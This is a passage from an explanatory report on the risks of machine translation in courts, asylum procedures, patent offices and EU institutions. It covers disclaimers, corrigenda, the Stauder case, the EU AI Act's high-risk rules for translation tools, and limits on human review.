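Neither decision bans machine translation. Current software would probably translate Wolting's question better, particularly if the user specified that a police officer was asking it. But without a record of the translation, a court still could not tell what the driver had read. The same applies to a notice that a court clerk translates on a public website and prints without keeping a copy.

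### Asylum statements

In an asylum case, a translation error can make a truthful applicant look dishonest. Officials compare the written statement with what the applicant says at interview, and may treat a difference as a sign that the applicant made the story up. Spulak cites a 2023 report in *The Guardian* that growing reliance on language apps was jeopardising some asylum applications in the United States.

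A sentence from the California records shows how such a difference can arise, although it comes from a request for a restraining order. The person said in Spanish that they were afraid "*si me hace algo*", meaning "if he (or she) does something to me". Spanish often leaves out the subject, and the app supplied the wrong one, producing "If you do something to me." In an asylum statement, the software might turn a threat from one police officer into a threat from several people. If the applicant then described one man at interview, the official would see two different accounts that both appeared to be the applicant's own.

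A patent applicant who suspects a translation error usually has an attorney and can file a better translation. An asylum seeker may not learn that the English translation differs from what they wrote until an official has refused the claim. Correcting the error at that point can look like another change to their account.

### When no translator is available

The best argument for machine translation is that people often cannot get a human translation. Translators and interpreters are scarce, especially for less common languages and in rural areas. Florencia Russ, a certified translator and head of a translation company, told Thomson Reuters that courts may postpone hearings when they cannot find one, which leaves people "in limbo". For someone in detention, a rough translation today may be more useful than a good one in three weeks. Several California courts tell people to bring a friend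 or relative to interpret. In a domestic violence case, the relative may be on the other side, a conflict of interest that machine translation at least avoids.

People who need a translation are the least able to spot mistakes in it. According to California Rural Legal Assistance, a court office in Yuba County gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence restraining order forms in English and told her to use Google Translate. She had to rely on the software both to understand the questions and to put her answers into English. She would have had no way of knowing if it confused her name with that of the man she feared.

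A shortage of translators does not justify using raw machine translation for a form like this. The same form goes to thousands of people, so a court can pay for one careful translation and reuse it until the law changes. Standard notices and most sentences in a summons can also be translated once and reused. If a professional translates the template, the clerk only has to add the name, date and address.

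Reports and evidence are different because each one is new. A court could give the person a machine translation of them at once, marked as unchecked, and have a translator check the allegations and recommendations before the hearing. In a 100-page dependency report, the translator might check only ten pages. The parent would still rely on the machine translation for the other 90, so their lawyer would need the right to have any disputed passage professionally translated without first proving that the machine translation was wrong.

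## Who answers for a mistranslation

The legal force of a text mainly determines who has to deal with a translation error. If an EU regulation is wrong in one language, the institutions can correct it or the Court of Justice can interpret it. If a free service mistranslates a text offered for information, the reader bears the risk, even if they cannot notice the mistake. The hardest cases involve translations that have no legal force of their own but lead an official to refuse a patent or search a car.

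### The cases side by side

| Text | Legal force | Who checks it | Disclaimer | Who can object | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | Authentic in 24 languages | Translators and lawyer-linguists | None | Anyone affected, through a court | Corrigendum, or the Court of Justice compares versions |
| Court of Justice judgment, language of the case | Authentic | Lawyer-linguist, sometimes a reviser | None | The parties | The Court explains or rectifies it |
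| Swiss federal law | Authentic in three languages | Federal translators | None | Anyone affected, through a court | Official correction, or a court compares versions |
| Canadian federal court decision | Official in both languages | The court's translators | None | The parties | The court amends it |
| Indian judgment in Hindi | Information only | Vetters | English prevails (Calcutta) | No published procedure | English prevails |
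| Machine-translated Commission web page | Information only | Usually nobody | No guarantee, no liability | No formal route | Original prevails |
| Patent Translate, WIPO Translate | Information only | Nobody | No liability (WIPO) | Users can report errors | Original prevails |
| Translation of a unitary patent | Information only | The owner, if anyone | No legal effect | An accused firm can demand a new one | Language of grant prevails |
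| Foreign document cited by a patent examiner | Evidence | Examiner, then applicant | Sometimes a software warning | The applicant, with evidence | Better translation |
| Child protection report, Orange County | Reading copy for a parent | No reported check of each one | None reported | The parent, by complaint | Depends on the complaint |
| Indictment translated for an EU defendant | Must allow a fair defence | The authority | None | The defendant | New translation |

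Binding texts get the most human checking and have no disclaimer. Raw machine output usually has a disclaimer instead of a check. This is a reasonable use of a limited budget, because errors in most raw pages do little harm.

Two of the information-only texts don't fit this pattern. Indian courts have people check the Hindi translations of their judgments, although the English version prevails. EU legislators wanted human translations of unitary patents, but the EPO does not check whether the owner has supplied one.

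The translations in the last three rows are more troubling because they can decide what happens to one person, even though they do not change the law. That person usually has to discover the error and complain. A patent applicant can often afford to do this, but a parent or defendant may have no second version to compare with the translation.

### Correcting an EU law

Before publication, the institutions' lawyer-linguists can change any language version of a law. Monjean-Decaudin stresses that, besides bringing the translations into line with the original draft, they may change the original itself if another wording better expresses the purpose of the rule.

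After publication, the institution can issue a corrigendum, a notice in the Official Journal that replaces the faulty words in the languages concerned. This works well for an obvious slip, but only once someone has noticed it. The reversed three-year test in the Romanian state aid regulation remained in force for more than six years.

Without a corrigendum, a court has to work out what the law means. The Court of Justice set out its method in *Stauder* (case 29/69). The case concerned a February 1969 Commission decision that allowed member states to sell surplus butter at a reduced price to people on certain welfare benefits. The decision existed in the four official languages of the time. In two versions, one of them German, buyers had to present a coupon showing their name. In the other two, the coupon only had to refer to the person concerned, so a number could be enough.

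Erich Stauder, who received benefits as a war victim, objected to giving his name to a shopkeeper in Ulm. A court in Stuttgart asked the Court of Justice whether the requirement was lawful. The Court replied that the decision could not be interpreted from one language version alone, because it had to apply the same way everywhere. It used all four versions to determine the author's real intention and aim. It then chose the most liberal reading that still achieved the aim, and held that the decision did not require a name.

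The Commission told the Court that a committee reviewing the draft had proposed dropping the name requirement. The Commission had meant to accept this change, but two versions still required a name. The error was human, since the Commission had no machine translation until the mid-1970s. Careful revision against the source might not have caught it if the reviser had been given the old draft.

The method in *Stauder* keeps the law uniform but disadvantages people who relied on the version in their own language. Under the *Skoma-Lux* judgment of 2007, a member state cannot enforce a regulation against individuals if the EU has not published it in that state's language. But since *CILFIT* in 1982, nobody has been able to rely solely on one published version. According to Clément-Wilz and colleagues, Van der Jeught tries to resolve this paradox by arguing that individuals should not bear the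 burden of inconsistencies between languages.

If everyone could rely on their own language version indefinitely, one mistranslation would create a different law in one country. A court could avoid this by applying the common meaning from now on without punishing anyone for having followed the published text. The rules on damages for infringing a unitary patent take a similar approach.

### When the reader cannot read the original

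When a translation is provided for information only, the original prevails. This rule protects the public body and also helps readers who know some of the source language, but readers who don't know the language have no way to act on the warning it gives them.

The EPO's *Disclaimer on AI use* covers the office's events and online content, including live translations, but not patents. The EPO tells users to treat the record in the original language as the official version and gives an email address for reporting important inaccuracies. People who need the translation probably won't know that there is anything to report, though someone who speaks both languages might use the address.

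A reader with access to the original can still show a doubtful passage to a translator or run it through another engine. But they first have to suspect a mistake, and fluent output gives them little reason to. In a dispute, they may be able to argue that they relied on the translation in good faith, but the disclaimer weakens that argument.

A better arrangement would give readers a right to a human translation when a decision depends on the text. A company accused of infringing a unitary patent already has this right, at the patent owner's expense. Public bodies could offer the same when they rely on a web page to refuse a permit or impose a fine, though they could not offer it for every page.

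### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets extra requirements, including accuracy and human oversight, for systems it classifies as high-risk. One high-risk category covers the administration of justice. According to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this category includes systems meant to help judges and other judicial authorities investigate and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to a case.

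These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them, partly because European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that providers need.

A system can belong to a high-risk category and still be exempt if it performs only a preparatory task. Recital 53 gives "translation of initial documents" as an example but does not define "initial". Recital 61 also excludes purely ancillary administrative work, such as communication between staff and removing names from judgments.

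The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these rules. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends for it, so adding a human reviewer does not take it out of that category. The exemption is narrow, and the provider assesses whether it applies. To count as preparatory, a task must come before the actual assessment and must not materially influence the decision. According to a companion chapter, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

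None of the official examples for courts covers translation between languages. The closest example, in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, is software that transcribes hearings. The Commission puts this outside the high-risk category because the software only records what people said, even though mistakes in a transcript may affect people's fundamental rights.

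For asylum cases, the draft guidelines treat translating interview transcripts as preparatory. The exemption does not cover a system that introduces elements missing from the applicant's statements, assesses credibility or links the statements to the law. The test is what the provider intends the system to do, so a neural engine that adds content by mistake could still be exempt. A system that also flagged suspicious answers would not be exempt, however accurate its translations.

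### Two uses in the same court

Suppose a court in Lyon receives 600 pages of Polish business records in a dispute over a late delivery. Court staff use a translation tool to find the pages about the delivery, then order human translations of those pages for the judge. This use is probably exempt because the tool translates initial documents before the assessment begins, and the judge relies on the human translations. If the tool also ranked the records by their value to the case, the exemption would be much harder to defend.

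Suppose the judge relies on a raw translation of one email to decide when the goods left the warehouse. The Polish could mean that the goods "have left" or "are ready to leave", and the software has translated it as "have left". The software's provider could compare it to transcription software, which also puts words into the file without evaluating them. However, the European Commission lists resolving an ambiguity among the functions that go beyond retrieving information and are likely to make a system high-risk. The email is also no longer an "initial" document once the judge uses it to decide the case.

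The argument for high-risk status seems stronger if a justice ministry commissioned the tool so judges can read foreign evidence. It seems weaker for a general service that a judge happens to use, because the provider may never have intended that use. Under Article 25 of the Act, however, a court that gives a general tool a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties.

The draft guidelines also leave systems intended for the parties and their lawyers out of the high-risk category. If the seller's lawyer had translated the email with the same software and filed the result, the judge would have read the same sentence, but the lawyer's tool would not be high-risk. The draft also excludes competition authorities and similar bodies when they act as administrators. By the same reasoning, patent examiners are probably not judicial authorities, even when they refuse an application because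 of a machine translation.

Even for a high-risk system, the duties mostly concern how the provider builds it and how the court uses it. They do not determine which reading of the email is correct.

### Public and commercial engines

Confidentiality is often the main reason to prefer an engine run by a public body. Skorupa-Wulczynska and Zannina describe eTranslation as central to the EU's machine translation services that comply with its data protection law. eTranslation deletes users' texts within a day, whereas Swiss federal staff may not enter sensitive or personal data into DeepL Pro, a commercial engine.

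Public ownership does not necessarily make a translation service safer, however. eTranslation runs partly on rented cloud servers, and its guidance on confidential documents is unclear. A commercial supplier can also offer strict terms, and a paying customer may be able to sue if the supplier breaks them, whereas the Commission accepts no liability for eTranslation's output. For the most sensitive files, an open model on a court's own computers may be safer than either, although the court then needs staff who can maintain it.

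A public operator can also trace some errors to their source. When eTranslation kept misspelling the Slovene word for "audiovisual", the Slovene department found the misspelling in the training data. A customer of a commercial service normally cannot search the supplier's training data, so they can only report the error or add the right term to a glossary.

Any office can test an engine from the outside, whoever owns it, by running the same set of difficult sentences through it every month. A commercial supplier may change its model between tests, so a good result in March is weak evidence that a translation made in June is accurate. The office should therefore save each important translation with its date and, if possible, the model version. Public operators could make outside checks easier by publishing error counts for each language, but the Commission and the EPO publish very little such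 data.

Dependence on a supplier can also limit improvements. The Hong Kong researchers could not retrain NiuTrans on their translators' corrections, so they had to change systems. The Commission's long dispute with Systran was partly about who owned the know-how in software that both had worked on. The Commission has more freedom with the EU Institutional LLM, because the licence lets it keep running and modifying the model whatever the original developer does.

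National administrations that use eTranslation depend on a supplier too. The service is free, but they do not control its budget, its engines or the rules on who may use it. An office should know how it would translate urgent documents if its usual engine became unavailable.

### Can human reviewers keep up?

The evidence on human review is mixed. In *Post-editing vs. translating in the legal context*, Killman and Rodríguez-Castro had 26 translators work on legal texts from English into Spanish. Their translations were significantly better, in the statistical sense, when they post-edited machine output than when they translated from scratch. Post-editing also saved time. The researchers scored the translations by a professional association's criteria and logged the time with software.

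This is good evidence that a machine draft doesn't necessarily make legal translation worse. But the participants were in an experiment and could expect someone to mark their work. A translator working to a tight deadline may check less carefully.

No study appears to have measured how many serious errors the revisers at these institutions miss. Indirect evidence suggests that even careful readers overlook some. In the Swiss benchmark, the two lawyers who marked each translation differed by at least 30 points out of 100 in 8% of cases. A critical error lowered the score by 40 points, so in some of these cases one lawyer may have seen a serious error that the other missed or judged less severely. The organisers of the patent-claims task also found serious faults in the work of the people they had asked to mark errors.

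More volume can cancel out the benefits of better software. Suppose an office publishes 1 million pages a year, its drafts contain one serious error per 50 pages, and revisers miss 10% of them:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2,000 serious errors published

The office then buys an engine that makes half as many serious errors and uses it to publish twice as many pages. The same revisers now have half as long for each page and miss 20%:

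2,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 4,000 serious errors published

Each page is as likely as before to contain a serious error, and the total number of serious errors doubles. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an office should not assume human review stays equally effective. Revisers may also become less alert when errors are rare, because after reading hundreds of correct sentences they come to trust the next one.

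Reviewing everything is realistic only for part of the EU's output. Clément-Wilz and colleagues put the number of translators in the EU institutions at about 4,300. The Commission, Parliament and Council together translated about 6.7 million pages in 2022. Over 220 working days, this comes to about seven pages per translator per day:

6,700,000 ÷ 4,300 ÷ 220 ≈ 7

Freelancers did some of this work, so the staff average was lower. That leaves time for a second person to compare the most important texts with the original, but not to check the 890 million pages eTranslation produced in 2025.

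Weaker review could also damage the sources that reviewers use. Wright, as quoted by Clément-Wilz and colleagues, says that Euramis currently receives high-quality human translations, not post-edited machine output, which creates a "virtuous circle" when eTranslation learns from them. She asks whether translation memories can stay reliable if future translations depend more on AI. This shift may already have begun, since Commission translators in Prieto Ramos's 2023 survey reported post-editing machine output about two thirds of the time, and their finished work goes into Euramis.

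### Grading documents by risk

Since nobody can check everything equally, Clément-Wilz and colleagues suggest classifying documents to decide how much AI to use for each type. The idea builds on Wright's argument that a translation should be fit for its purpose. The amount of human checking would also depend on the document. An office might publish a raw translation of an event notice, have one translator post-edit a policy paper, and require two people to compare a draft regulation with its source.

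They also point to research for the European Parliament's culture committee on multilingual websites, which covered both the formal legal reasons for translating a page and the practical effects of a language policy on readers. The second criterion is essential because a web page explaining how to renew a residence permit has no legal force, but a wrong deadline on it could lead someone to lose their right to stay. A grade based only on legal force would put that page in the same group as the event notice.

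One of the harder objections to answer is that documents influence each other. Somssich found that new terms often appear in policy papers before legislation. A poor term in a lightly checked paper can therefore return from Euramis when someone translates the law. An office could deal with this by having a terminologist check new terms in every document, even when nobody revises the rest.

The right level of checking may also vary within a document. As with the Indian judgments, the order at the end of a long text may deserve a much closer check than the rest, and so may deadlines, exceptions and negations wherever they occur. Software or staff would first have to find these in the original, because searching only the translation would miss any that the engine had left out.

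Grading may also disadvantage speakers of languages that machines translate less well. In Orange County, the Vietnamese output needed far more correction than the Spanish, so the same light check for both would have left Vietnamese readers with worse translations. The grade should therefore depend on both the document and the engine's measured quality in each language.

Budget pressure could gradually push documents into cheaper grades. Monjean-Decaudin expects translators to spend more time checking quality and less time translating. If they rarely translate difficult texts themselves, they may also become worse at judging machine translations of them. An office could limit both problems by having translators produce some important texts without a machine draft, and by recording who lowered a document's grade and why.

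A translation can need a closer check after publication, for instance when an examiner relies on a patent translation that an office produced only for information. The translation service cannot predict every later use, so the official who wants to rely on the translation should have to order the check, and the official's institution should pay for it.
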